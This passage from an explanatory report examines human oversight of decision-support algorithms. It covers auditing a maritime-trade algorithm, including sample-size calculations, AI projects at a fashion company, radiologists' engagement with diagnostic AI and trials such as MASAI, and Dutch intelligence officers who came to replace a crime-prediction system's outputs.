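Grønsund and Aanestad (2020), in *Augmenting the algorithm*, followed an organisation in international maritime trade for two years while it introduced an algorithm to support data analysis and prediction. The organisation rearranged the work several times rather than handing it from people to software in a single step. It created new roles instead of replacing its people, and redirected their expertise towards making the algorithm more accurate.

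### Auditing and altering

The new human work consisted of auditing and altering. Auditing means producing a ground truth and comparing the algorithm's output with it. Altering means changing the algorithm or how the organisation collects the data it uses, which Grønsund and Aanestad call the data acquisition architecture. Data collection matters because changing the model cannot recover facts that were never recorded.

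An invented example shows how auditing and altering an algorithm work together. Suppose an algorithm records a delivery whenever a tanker stops within two kilometres of an oil terminal. An analyst checks a sample of deliveries by hand against port records and finds four that never happened. In each case the ship had anchored nearby to wait for a berth. A developer adds a rule that the ship must also rise in the water, as it does when it unloads. This removes most of the false deliveries, but some crews report their ship's depth late or not at all, so the company starts buying reports from port agents as well. The analyst then audits a new sample, including deliveries that the old version got right, in case the new rule gets some of those wrong.

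A reviewer who approved deliveries one by one would have corrected those four and seen the same mistake again the following week. Suppose the algorithm records 10,000 deliveries a month and 2% are wrong, with 40 of the 200 errors coming from the anchorage. A reviewer who reads every record and catches 60% of the errors would correct about 24 of those 40, and would have to do so again every month. Repairing the rule could prevent all 40 from then on.

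However, an audit may come too late to correct the outputs it examines. Grønsund and Aanestad call the arrangement a human-in-the-loop pattern, using the phrase more loosely than Baum and Laux do. The auditor is on the loop if the algorithm's figures go out before anyone audits them.

Auditing also gives an organisation a reason to keep people who can do the analysis unaided. An auditor who starts from the algorithm's answer and checks whether it looks plausible is exposed to automation bias. To produce a ground truth, auditors must reach their own answer, and doing this regularly keeps them in practice. Grønsund and Aanestad consider the arrangement strategically important because it helps the organisation keep the algorithm in line with its requirements and with changes in its environment. Managers may still be tempted to cut it to save money, since they are paying people to redo work that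 a computer has already done.

### How many outputs to check

An auditor who redid every analysis would make the algorithm pointless, so auditors normally check a sample. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen output is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this must be no more than 5%:

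*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

If 2% of outputs are wrong, *n* must be at least 148.3, so the auditor needs 149 outputs. The batch size hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Chance that 149 checks include an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
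| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |

An auditor who finds no errors in 149 outputs can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 2%, but could easily have missed rarer errors. If one output in a thousand is wrong and each error costs a client millions, a clean audit of this size gives little assurance.

Measuring the error rate takes more work than detecting that errors exist. At a rate of 2%, a sample of 149 contains three errors on average. An auditor who finds exactly three can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.4% and 6%.

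Errors can also cluster. Suppose one small port accounts for 1% of outputs and the algorithm gets half of them wrong. These errors make up only 0.5% of all outputs, so a random sample of 149 has an almost 50% chance of missing them all, even though half the figures a client buys for that port would be wrong. A sample of five outputs from that port alone would include at least one error 97% of the time, which is a good reason to sample each port separately as well as the whole batch.

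Errors clustered in time are a bigger problem if the auditor samples from only one period. If the algorithm fails completely for one week and works perfectly for the rest of the year, about 2% of the year's outputs are wrong. A random sample of 149 outputs from the whole year has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong output. If the auditor instead takes all 149 from one randomly chosen week, the chance is one in 52.

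The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every wrong output they see. If they recognise only 60%, they need 249 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing an error.

### When the ground truth is wrong too

Ships broadcast their positions through the automatic identification system (AIS), and analysts use these broadcasts to work out where oil and gas are going. Some of the positions are false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* reports simulated locations for a number of ships, including military ones. Over the years, analysts had noticed ships apparently crossing Antarctica and circling in the Utah desert. False positions in a busy shipping lane are harder to spot because they look like real ones.

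In *When the Map Lies*, Hadjinikolis (2026) argues that analysts should treat AIS broadcasts as claims. He recommends that they distinguish between normal movement, suspect signals, gaps in coverage and cases they can't resolve. He first published the article through Vortexa, an energy-analytics company with a commercial interest in persuading clients that raw data need expert treatment. However, the false tracks independently support his warning.

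If auditors compare an algorithm's output with the same broadcasts that went into it, the two may agree because both are wrong. A useful ground truth needs a separate source, such as a port's record of what a ship unloaded. The last category that Hadjinikolis recommends also helps, because an auditor who has to mark every output right or wrong will guess in doubtful cases, and those guesses then count as ground truth.

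### Two projects at one fashion company

Auditors can explain an error to developers only if the two groups talk to each other. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, a 2024 working paper by Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, compares two projects at a multinational fashion company that the researchers call Weave. Developers obtained the knowledge they needed in one project but not in the other. One of the researchers followed Weave's AI team from October 2019 to December 2023, as it grew from ten developers to more than fifty. The team reported directly to the chief operating officer, so it didn't have to compete with other departments for resources, but it had no authority to make anyone in those departments explain their work.

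The first project concerned how Weave distributed stock. Each week, ten employees called allocators decided how to divide about 5,000 products among roughly 180 North American stores. Their software forecast sales and suggested quantities in proportion, so a store with 20% of a product's forecast sales would get 20% of the stock. The allocators often overrode it, for example because they knew a particular store would sell the product more slowly. These overrides corrected individual shipments but did not fix the poor forecasts.

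The head of allocators supervised all ten allocators and told them to make time for the developers. The allocators described their work consistently and made the same complaint about the forecasts. The developers replaced the forecasting model, a weighted average of past sales, with a neural network and left the allocators' screens unchanged. They tested the new model on historical sales, then gave it to a few allocators in summer 2021. The developers' results suggested that allocation decisions improved, and by early 2022 every allocator had the tool.

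In the second project, the same developers tried to improve how stores scheduled their staff. They began with the finance managers, who suspected that some store managers were bad at scheduling. The finance team had already given stores a spreadsheet that used forecast sales to set a maximum number of working hours. One store manager admitted adjusting the inputs until the spreadsheet showed the desired payroll percentage. Another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week with a maximum of 1,814. The company's records would have shown these managers using the tool, although it had little influence on their schedules.

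The developers had difficulty reaching the store managers. The store managers reported to 36 district managers, who reported to area and regional managers, so the developers had to work down the hierarchy again for each store. They selected nine store managers and eventually spoke to five. At a store in Los Angeles, they waited almost half an hour and then saw only an assistant manager, because the manager was busy with a window display.

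The people they did reach disagreed about what a good schedule was. Finance managers wanted to keep payroll low relative to sales. District managers wanted staff in the store when customers were there. Store managers cared most about giving their senior staff a full 40 hours, because they thought shorter hours would damage morale. After almost a year, the developers were still considering several tools. They chose the finance team's proposal, largely because that team was the most involved, even though they had seen store managers ignore a similar tool. A trial in 20 stores found no effect on revenue or costs compared with a control group. Weave scrapped the tool in November 2023 and began looking for one to buy.

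### What made the difference

The developers used the same methods both times and had more experience the second time, so a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Narayanan and colleagues point instead to how Weave had organised the two tasks. One group with one boss was responsible for allocation. It was most of their work, and they all did it in much the same way. Three groups claimed a say in scheduling, and the store managers who did it regarded it as a minor part of their job. Practice also varied between stores because some had only two workers on site at a time and others had more than seventy on the roster.

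All these differences favoured the first project, so comparing the two projects can't show which difference mattered most. The type of problem may also have mattered. Developers can check a sales forecast against later sales, but they can judge a schedule only against a goal, and Weave had not chosen one. The mutual learning that van den Broek and colleagues saw in hiring is harder when the experts disagree among themselves about what the system is for.

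Narayanan and colleagues suggest giving developers some authority, for example by setting a deadline for experts to answer meeting requests, or appointing product managers with some authority over the experts as go-betweens. A deadline would probably have got the developers into the stores sooner, but someone senior would still have had to decide whether payroll, customer traffic or morale came first.

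At Weave, the allocators kept asking how the project was going and made specific suggestions, while the store managers were reluctant. Fear of replacement doesn't explain this difference, because the allocators had the most to lose and the store managers' jobs consisted mostly of other tasks. Narayanan and colleagues cite earlier research that found experts may withhold or obscure what they know if they think developers will use it to replace them. Their possible explanation for what happened at Weave is that experts cooperate when they expect a tool to improve the work they care about most.

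The allocators also had instructions from their boss and seem to have believed that the company couldn't do without them. "If you had perfect [sales forecasts], you wouldn't need us anymore," one said, and pointed out that the company didn't have such forecasts. By the end of 2023, Weave employed about half as many allocators as before. Narayanan and colleagues report this in a footnote and say executives seemed to have decided that the new tool made the other half unnecessary.

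So the allocators would have had good reason to be afraid. Other experts at Weave may be less forthcoming in future, even if they don't openly refuse to cooperate. Karunakaran, Kellogg and Wiesenfeld (2026) warn in *AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here's How to Support Them* that the people closest to the work often drop out quietly when they lack support.

The cuts also leave fewer people to check the forecasts. If the remaining allocators usually accept the forecasts, they may lose skill and become slower to notice when shoppers' habits change. The maritime organisation had its experts work on improving its algorithm, whereas Weave used its experts' knowledge to improve its own and then cut their number. Weave's approach was cheaper, and it may be safe if the developers keep comparing forecasts with sales.

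### How far the shipping case generalises

Grønsund and Aanestad studied a single organisation, in a field where predictions are unusually easy to audit. An algorithm's prediction of a ship's next port normally has no effect on where the ship goes. Analysts can therefore compare any prediction with the ship's actual destination, whether or not the company acted on it. MultiCo had no such way to check its rejections.

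Weave's stock forecasts fall between shipping and hiring in how visible their errors are. If a store receives too many handbags, the surplus stays on the shelf and everyone can see the error. If it receives ten and sells them all, it might have sold fifteen with more stock, but the record shows only ten sales. A model trained on that record could recommend ten again. Auditors who only compare forecasts with sales will miss this kind of error, so they also need to look at how quickly stores sell out, or send a few stores extra stock as a test.

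Some fields have no agreed answer to compare with the output. In medicine, experts can disagree about a diagnosis from the same scan. When people and software each have incomplete information, a disagreement between them doesn't show which is wrong. *Distributed seeing*, a case study of sports trading, found that traders and algorithms each perceived the market in specific but incomplete ways. Later events are less help in checking an algorithm in sports trading than in shipping, because a single result is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a team given a 70% chance loses, the estimate may still have been correct. An auditor would have to check whether, over many such matches, about 70% of those teams won.

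Even when later events show whether an output was right, somebody may already have relied on a wrong one. A trader who bought oil because the algorithm wrongly reported a delivery doesn't get the money back when the analyst finds the error. Repairing the algorithm a week later may be good enough for a company that sells thousands of estimates if each error does little harm, but outputs that could cause irreversible harm still need approval before anyone uses them.

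## Hospital diagnosis: doctors who question the AI's result and doctors who do not

In hospitals, the person reviewing an AI output is usually a doctor who could have made the diagnosis without it. That should make review more effective than at MultiCo, where the first-stage recruiters saw little besides a score. According to BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before they take effect.

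Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf studied what happens when doctors and AI disagree about a scan. In 2019 they observed radiologists at a large US teaching hospital they call Urbanside. They wrote one paper about the managers choosing AI tools and another about radiologists who already used them.

### Five tools that disappointed

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists. The managers chose five tools with impressive published results, and paid most attention to the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect tool.

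The managers then tested each tool on Urbanside's own patients. The table shows where the developers and the hospital got the answers they treated as correct. The score for the brain-tumour tool measures how much its outline of a tumour overlaps with an expert's.

| Tool | Published score | Developers' ground truth | Urbanside's ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
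| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.99 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies or one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |

All five tools did worse than the managers had expected. The brain-tumour tool's outline included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

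At first the managers looked for faults in the tools. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and none of the patient's clinical details. The experts who read mammograms for the developers had not looked at the patients' earlier images, because the developers wanted people and AI to work from the same evidence. Radiologists normally regard skipping the earlier images as malpractice.

Then the managers examined their own ground truth. They projected one of their expert's tumour outlines, found patches in it, and argued about how each would have drawn it. Their field had several standards for outlining a tumour, and each gave a different result. One manager asked, "The standard we use is the radiologists' read, but is the radiologist right?" The bone-age experts did not know how often they agreed with each other, or even with themselves on a second reading.

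Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing know-what from know-how. A label records an expert's conclusion but not how the expert reached it, which may have involved comparing old scans, phoning a colleague or ordering another test. Experts who label thousands of images for a developer often skip those steps, so their labels can be less reliable than their diagnoses of real patients.

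Unreliable labels can make a tool look better or worse than it is. Suppose an expert labels scans as "cancer" or "no cancer" and gets 10% of them wrong. A perfect tool would agree with the expert on only 90% of the scans, while a tool that repeated all the expert's mistakes would agree on 100%. A tool as accurate as the expert, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the expert's, would agree on 82%. Managers who saw that figure might think the tool was much worse than their staff.

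This may have happened with the two breast tools. Their developers had used biopsies or a year of follow-up, which are stronger evidence than a radiologist's opinion, while Urbanside relied mostly on one radiologist. The disappointing pilots could therefore reflect errors by the hospital's experts as well as by the tools. One manager said that both the mammogram tool and the radiologists had been wrong in many cases.

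The managers put the breast tools on hold but moved ahead with the other three. They thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would improve it. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so managers tolerated false alarms as long as the tool didn't miss urgent cases. They also changed its label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which altered how many patients moved up the queue. The ground truth for that condition thus depended partly on how the hospital wanted to use its doctors' time.

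### One department out of three

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, compared 40 radiologists in three departments at Urbanside hospital. The researchers watched them for more than 500 hours and recorded over 1,000 diagnoses, some made with AI and some without. The radiologists looked for lung cancer, looked for breast cancer, or estimated the age of children's bones. In all three departments, they formed their own opinion before opening the AI's result, which came without reasons and differed from their opinion in most of the observed cases.

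Only the lung radiologists regularly investigated these disagreements. They were searching CT scans, which show the chest in thin slices, for small growths called nodules. When the AI marked a spot they had not noticed, they zoomed in on it and scrolled through the neighboring slices, because a blood vessel usually continues from slice to slice, whereas a nodule ends abruptly. They also changed the contrast to judge the spot's density and looked for it on the patient's older scans.

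After these checks, the doctors often changed their diagnosis. One doctor examined three marks that puzzled him, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another quickly dismissed two marks as pieces of bone that can resemble nodules. The checks took extra time from doctors who were already overworked, though Lebovitz and colleagues don't say how many minutes. The doctors thought the checks were worth the time. When the AI failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist set the case aside, called the technician, and only reluctantly finished the report without it.

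Breast radiologists had less time. Each assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on a case. Over the years they had seen the AI mark a lot of harmless tissue, so they glanced at its marks and usually dismissed them. "It's actually just another step for me to do," one said. They also ignored the AI when it failed to mark something that worried them, since they didn't think the lack of a mark could justify skipping a biopsy. They were most troubled by deciding whether an abnormality was malignant, and the AI's circles on the image did little to help with that.

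In the bone-age department, the radiologists compared an X-ray of a child's hand with a book containing one standard image for each year of age. The AI gave ages in years and months, and the radiologists couldn't understand how it reached such precise figures and had little to check them against. One radiologist thought a boy's bones were between eight and nine years old, while the AI put them close to ten. She looked at the X-ray and the book again, learned nothing new and kept her estimate. Urbanside had not installed software that could have highlighted the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the AI.

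Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments: how much the AI reduced the doctors' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. All three favoured the lung department over at least one of the others, so the comparison can't show how much each mattered. The bone-age case suggests that extra time alone is not enough, because a doctor who can only look at the same picture again may gain no better grounds for a decision.

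Lebovitz and colleagues argue that human review is close to automation when doctors don't question the AI's result. That would be true of doctors who accepted every result, but the breast and bone-age radiologists in their study mostly ignored the AI and kept their own diagnoses. Their patients got roughly the care they would have had without AI. Ignoring the AI avoids its errors, but the hospital still pays for a tool that contributes almost nothing.

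The study also does not show that the lung patients fared better, because it did not track their outcomes. The lung radiologists investigated when the AI disagreed with them, but when both found nothing they felt reassured and moved on, so nothing would have prompted a second look if both had missed the same nodule.

### How doctors' knowledge gets into a tool

Urbanside's radiologists could reject a result, but the tool did not learn from these rejections. US rules at the time required hospitals to use a fixed version of each tool, and vendors needed new approval for changes. *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence* (Pieper and Gleasure, 2025) describes a tool in Germany that developers adjusted twice a year using new data and comments from users.

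The tool, made by Siemens Healthineers, looks for five common problems on chest X-rays, including nodules and collapsed lungs. Pieper and Gleasure conducted 24 interviews with its developers and with doctors at a group of radiology practices and the hospitals connected to it. Doctors contributed their knowledge to the tool in two ways. Radiologists on the development team helped set the ground truth and later evaluated images the AI had processed. Radiologists who used the tool at work reported recurring errors to the team.

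Radiologists learned that the AI was useful for finding nodules late in a long day but did poorly with very sick patients who had several diseases. As they gained experience, they valued its confirmation less, and the developers had to expand the system to keep them interested. This is some evidence of mutual learning, but the evidence is clearer that the developers changed their product than that they changed how they decide what is true.

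The tool also made the radiologists' knowledge available to other doctors. Internists and surgeons used it at night and at weekends, when they had to read X-rays without a radiologist. Several found that it made them look more carefully, and Pieper and Gleasure compare it to a teacher. But these doctors were the least able to notice its mistakes. One radiologist expected a doctor in this position to feel much better about sending a patient home if the AI showed nothing. That reassurance is dangerous if the AI has missed something.

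Hospitals reduced this risk by discussing ambiguous cases at daily meetings, where radiologists could challenge the AI's recommendation. Pieper and Gleasure did not measure whether diagnoses improved, and they chose participants who used the tool regularly and were willing to talk about it. Doctors who had stopped using it might have given different accounts.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

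A hospital that buys an accurate AI tool usually expects it to make doctors more accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that people seldom examine this assumption. Researchers can test it in an experiment by deciding in advance when the AI will be wrong.

In an early test of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. For each mammogram they saw a suggestion, supposedly from an AI, which was correct for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience gave considerable protection, but very experienced readers still fell from 82% to 46%.

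A common remedy is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing because it forces people to think through the case themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos argued in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer did not help in a newer trial. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others first classified the recording alone and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

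The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. In fact, they had edited its answers so that it got nine out of ten right in the first block of recordings, then six, then five, then none. They also put the picture of the heart sound out of step with the audio in the last block, as an extra clue that something was broken.

In the first block, participants were right about 81% of the time. They would have been right 90% of the time if they had accepted every AI answer. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, and participants caught 58% of these errors. Random guessing would have caught 50%.

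In the first block, their independence made them less accurate than the AI alone. To score 81%, they must have overridden between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, however many of its errors they caught. By the break-even formula, doctors who catch 58% of the errors of an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases can override only about 6.5% of its correct answers before their review lowers accuracy. Their review therefore added errors while the AI was working well, and they still missed too many of the AI's errors when its performance dropped.

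Participants who classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw it first. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. With only 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't prove that forming a view first did harm. But this group's unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, while their final answers in the last three blocks were less accurate than their unaided ones, because they often dropped a correct answer after seeing the faulty AI's result.

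Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

Schlicker and colleagues think participants may have doubted themselves instead of the AI. The group that answered first became less confident in its own unaided judgements even though those judgements were no worse. The researchers also say this confidence fell faster than trust in the AI, but call the finding exploratory. Across both groups, trust and confidence after seeing the AI's answer each fell by a little under 0.4 points on a five-point scale.

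At Urbanside, the same procedure had the opposite effect. The breast radiologists also formed a view first, then stuck to it and dismissed the AI. They had years of experience with its false alarms, while Schlicker's participants were new to their AI and had been told it was 96% accurate. A first opinion gives a doctor something to compare with the AI's answer, but the doctor still has to decide which to believe. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how doctors may reject correct outputs that contradict their first impression and accept wrong ones that fit it.

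The trial was a laboratory exercise with no patients to examine and no clinical history beyond age group and sex. An AI that drops from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases is also unusual. A real fault may be subtler and so harder to notice, although a doctor with the patient in the room would have more evidence against a wrong answer.

### Mammography screening with fewer readers

The experiments contained far more AI errors than a good tool should make in practice. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in a real breast-screening programme, randomly assigning more than 105,000 women to screening with or without it. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in European screening.

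In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The readers could see the score, and for the riskier mammograms the software also marked suspicious areas. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, but the AI's score determined which ones got a second reader. If a tenth of the mammograms go to two readers, 100 mammograms take 110 readings, instead of the 200 needed when all of them get two readers.

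Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) that this arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%. Screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI. Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so detecting more is not always better. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Many of these were missed at screening or grew quickly afterwards.

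Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published those results in *The Lancet* in 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers with AI to nearly a fifth more. The result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Screening with AI found 80.5% of all the cancers that came to light before the next round, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women got a correct all-clear.

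This trial is much stronger evidence about patient care than a laboratory test with 48 people, and it supports using this AI with this division of work in a programme like Sweden's. It doesn't show that the radiologists were good at catching the AI's mistakes, because it compared two complete workflows. When the AI gives a low score to a mammogram that contains a cancer, only one radiologist reads it, and the low score may reassure that radiologist. Some of the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 may have been missed in this way, but the AI group still did at least about as well overall.

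### Better than the doctor, but poorly checked

A doctor can do better with an AI than alone, even if she often fails to correct its mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a doctor is right in 80% of cases without help. With AI, she is right in 90% of the cases where the AI is right, because it sometimes saves her from a mistake, but in only 50% of the cases where it is wrong, because it sometimes misleads her.

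| AI's accuracy | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 80% | 86% |
| 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 80% | 74% |
| 0% | 80% | 50% |

An AI that is 95% accurate misdiagnoses 50 of 1,000 patients. The doctor corrects 25 of these errors but changes 95 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, so 120 patients are misdiagnosed. That is well below the 200 she would have got wrong without the AI, but more than twice the 50 the AI would have got wrong without her.

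The gain comes from the 950 patients for whom the AI was right. The other 50 are worse off on average than if the doctor had never seen the AI's answer. She would have diagnosed 40 of them correctly on her own, assuming their cases were no harder than the rest, but with the AI she diagnoses only 25 correctly. A trial that reports only average accuracy will show the overall gain but not this loss. If the AI malfunctions and gives wrong answers for every patient, the loss extends to all of them.

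Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of whether human oversight has succeeded. The first is whether doctor and AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second, weaker test is whether they do at least as well as the doctor alone. Their participants failed the first test when the AI was reliable and the second when it wasn't. The MASAI trial met a version of the second test, since radiologists with AI did at least as well as pairs of radiologists without it. The trial had no AI-only group, so the first test can't be applied to it.

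The two standards suit different purposes. The second is enough for a hospital that wants better diagnoses than its doctors now make. If the hospital tells patients that the doctor is there to protect them from the AI's errors, it should also know how often doctors correct those errors, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

MASAI's division of labour also avoids part of the problem in the table. The AI mostly shows a radiologist where to look and sends risky images to a second person. If it marks a harmless spot, the radiologist can check it and dismiss it, as the lung radiologists did at Urbanside. The AI's misses are still dangerous, because they leave the radiologist no mark to question.

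### Colonoscopy after months with AI

In the table, the doctor's accuracy without help stays at 80%, but regular use of AI could lower it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four centres in Poland where doctors used AI that highlights possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from before and after the centres introduced it.

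The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. Allowing for chance, the true fall was probably between about 1.5 and 10.5 percentage points. A six-point fall would mean that doctors now found no adenoma in roughly one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

The study was observational and compared different patients before and after, so other changes during those months, such as in the mix of patients or the number of procedures each doctor performed, could have contributed to the fall in adenoma detection. The researchers tried to adjust for some differences, but only a randomized comparison could rule out the rest. Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but grown used to waiting for a highlighted box, and searched less carefully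 when there wasn't one. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the missed adenomas would be just as harmful to patients.

Deskilling is another reason for hospitals to have doctors form a view before seeing the AI's result, which was already the rule at Urbanside. Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit for accuracy, but suggest that the practice may preserve diagnostic skill while making examinations longer.

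Like Gaube and colleagues, Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to watch for malfunctions across many patients instead of leaving this to individual doctors. Training every doctor to understand the software is a weaker solution. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare*, a commentary based on workshops and observation in hospitals, warns that continual "digital literacy" training burdens medical staff and creates a false sense of security, because the training doesn't make them software specialists.

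A hospital could also switch the AI off for a random share of examinations. This would keep doctors practised at working without the AI and show how well they now do alone, which the hospital needs to know to judge whether the AI helps. Patients in that share would lose any benefit the AI offers, so the hospital would have to keep the share small and could ask a second doctor to check the results.

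## Predictive policing in the Netherlands: officers who stand between the algorithm and the patrol

A police officer who doubts a prediction of next week's burglaries can't check it the way a radiologist can recheck a scan, because the burglaries haven't happened yet. The Dutch police still had office staff, called intelligence officers, review the output of their crime-prediction system for the managers who decided where patrols should go. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes how the intelligence officers came to replace the system's predictions with their own judgement.

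Lauren Waardenburg did the fieldwork over 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019, at a police station in a large Dutch city. She observed the intelligence department, which had about 15 staff, for 565 hours, sat in on 47 management meetings and conducted 33 formal interviews. The study is also a chapter of her doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021), which also has a chapter on emergency-response officers and the reports they write.

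### What the map showed

The Dutch police got the idea for the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) from PredPol, an American product, but built it themselves because they didn't want to share sensitive data with an outside company. Rienks and Schuilenburg (2020) distinguish between predicting where and when a crime will happen and predicting who will commit it or fall victim to it, as the Chicago police have done. CAS predicted places and times, and its developers left out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

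They divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, they took three years of history at two-week intervals, which produced 76 rows of data. Each row contained 47 variables for predicting crime. Of these, 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 described the area's population and housing, such as the number of one-parent households and the average house price. Each row also recorded whether the crime being predicted happened in the following two weeks.

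The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability:

*s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Each *x* is the value of a variable, and training sets the weights, *b*, so that the probabilities fit the recorded crimes as well as possible. Every week the software calculated new probabilities and coloured the squares whose probability exceeded a threshold, with darker colours for higher probabilities. The user chose a type of crime and a four-hour period to see the corresponding map.

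The police wanted managers to use these maps when they assigned patrols and specialised teams, but the managers left the system to the intelligence officers. "You lost me at http," one manager told them. Until then, the intelligence officers had mostly looked things up in police databases, a low-status job that required no knowledge of technology or police work. After a trial in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the police academy proposed that the intelligence officers also update the predictions with local news, add useful details and explain why a crime was likely. The developers agreed, but didn't think this required any understanding of the model.

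### From passing on predictions to replacing them

At first, the intelligence officers passed on every prediction. For each of four types of crime, they clicked through all 42 four-hour periods of the week, 168 selections in total, and typed the predictions into a Word document. They didn't know what managers needed and were afraid to leave out one that might come true. Managers found the list too long and too vague to use. Waardenburg calls the intelligence officers "messengers" at this stage.

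The intelligence officers became "interpreters" when they began to learn about police work. They printed out predictions and asked patrol officers what was going on in the area, what the houses were like and what locks people had. Managers told them to keep it short, so they cut the weekly list from an average of 28 periods and 56 locations to five periods and two locations. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them and added details to others, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts. The developers had kept individuals out of the model, but the intelligence officers added possible suspects at the managers' request before the managers received the predictions. One intelligence officer described adding a name and a picture if the same suspect kept being active in an area.

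The managers were pleased and invited the intelligence officers to their regular meetings, setting aside about 20 minutes for the officers' advice. The station also won a national award for the largest fall in burglaries, 47% in one year, and managers gave the algorithm much of the credit. Waardenburg points out that criminals may have switched to crimes that take less work. The station with the largest fall has probably also been lucky, so the award is weak evidence that the algorithm or the people interpreting it reduced burglaries.

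In the last stage, the intelligence officers became "curators" who chose what managers heard about. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool for coding and searching police reports. The tool showed past patterns and made no predictions, but the officers could see how it worked. They now formed their own view first and sometimes checked it against CAS afterwards. They gave managers a single slide with a short recommendation, for example to test drivers for alcohol and drugs at certain places on weekend nights. The slide named no source, and managers usually followed the recommendation. The head of the intelligence department did not want managers involved in choosing tools, and neither the managers nor the developers realised that CAS had become marginal.

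Near the end of the fieldwork, intelligence officers from other stations also stressed at joint meetings that they needed to replace predictions, so this was probably not limited to one department.

### Why nobody explained a red square

The intelligence officers gave up on CAS largely because they couldn't find out why a square had turned red. One of them, whom Waardenburg calls Fred, explained that the right response depended on the reason. He could recommend patrols if there had been many past burglaries, but if the square was red because the residents were wealthy, it made more sense to warn them and get them to improve their locks.

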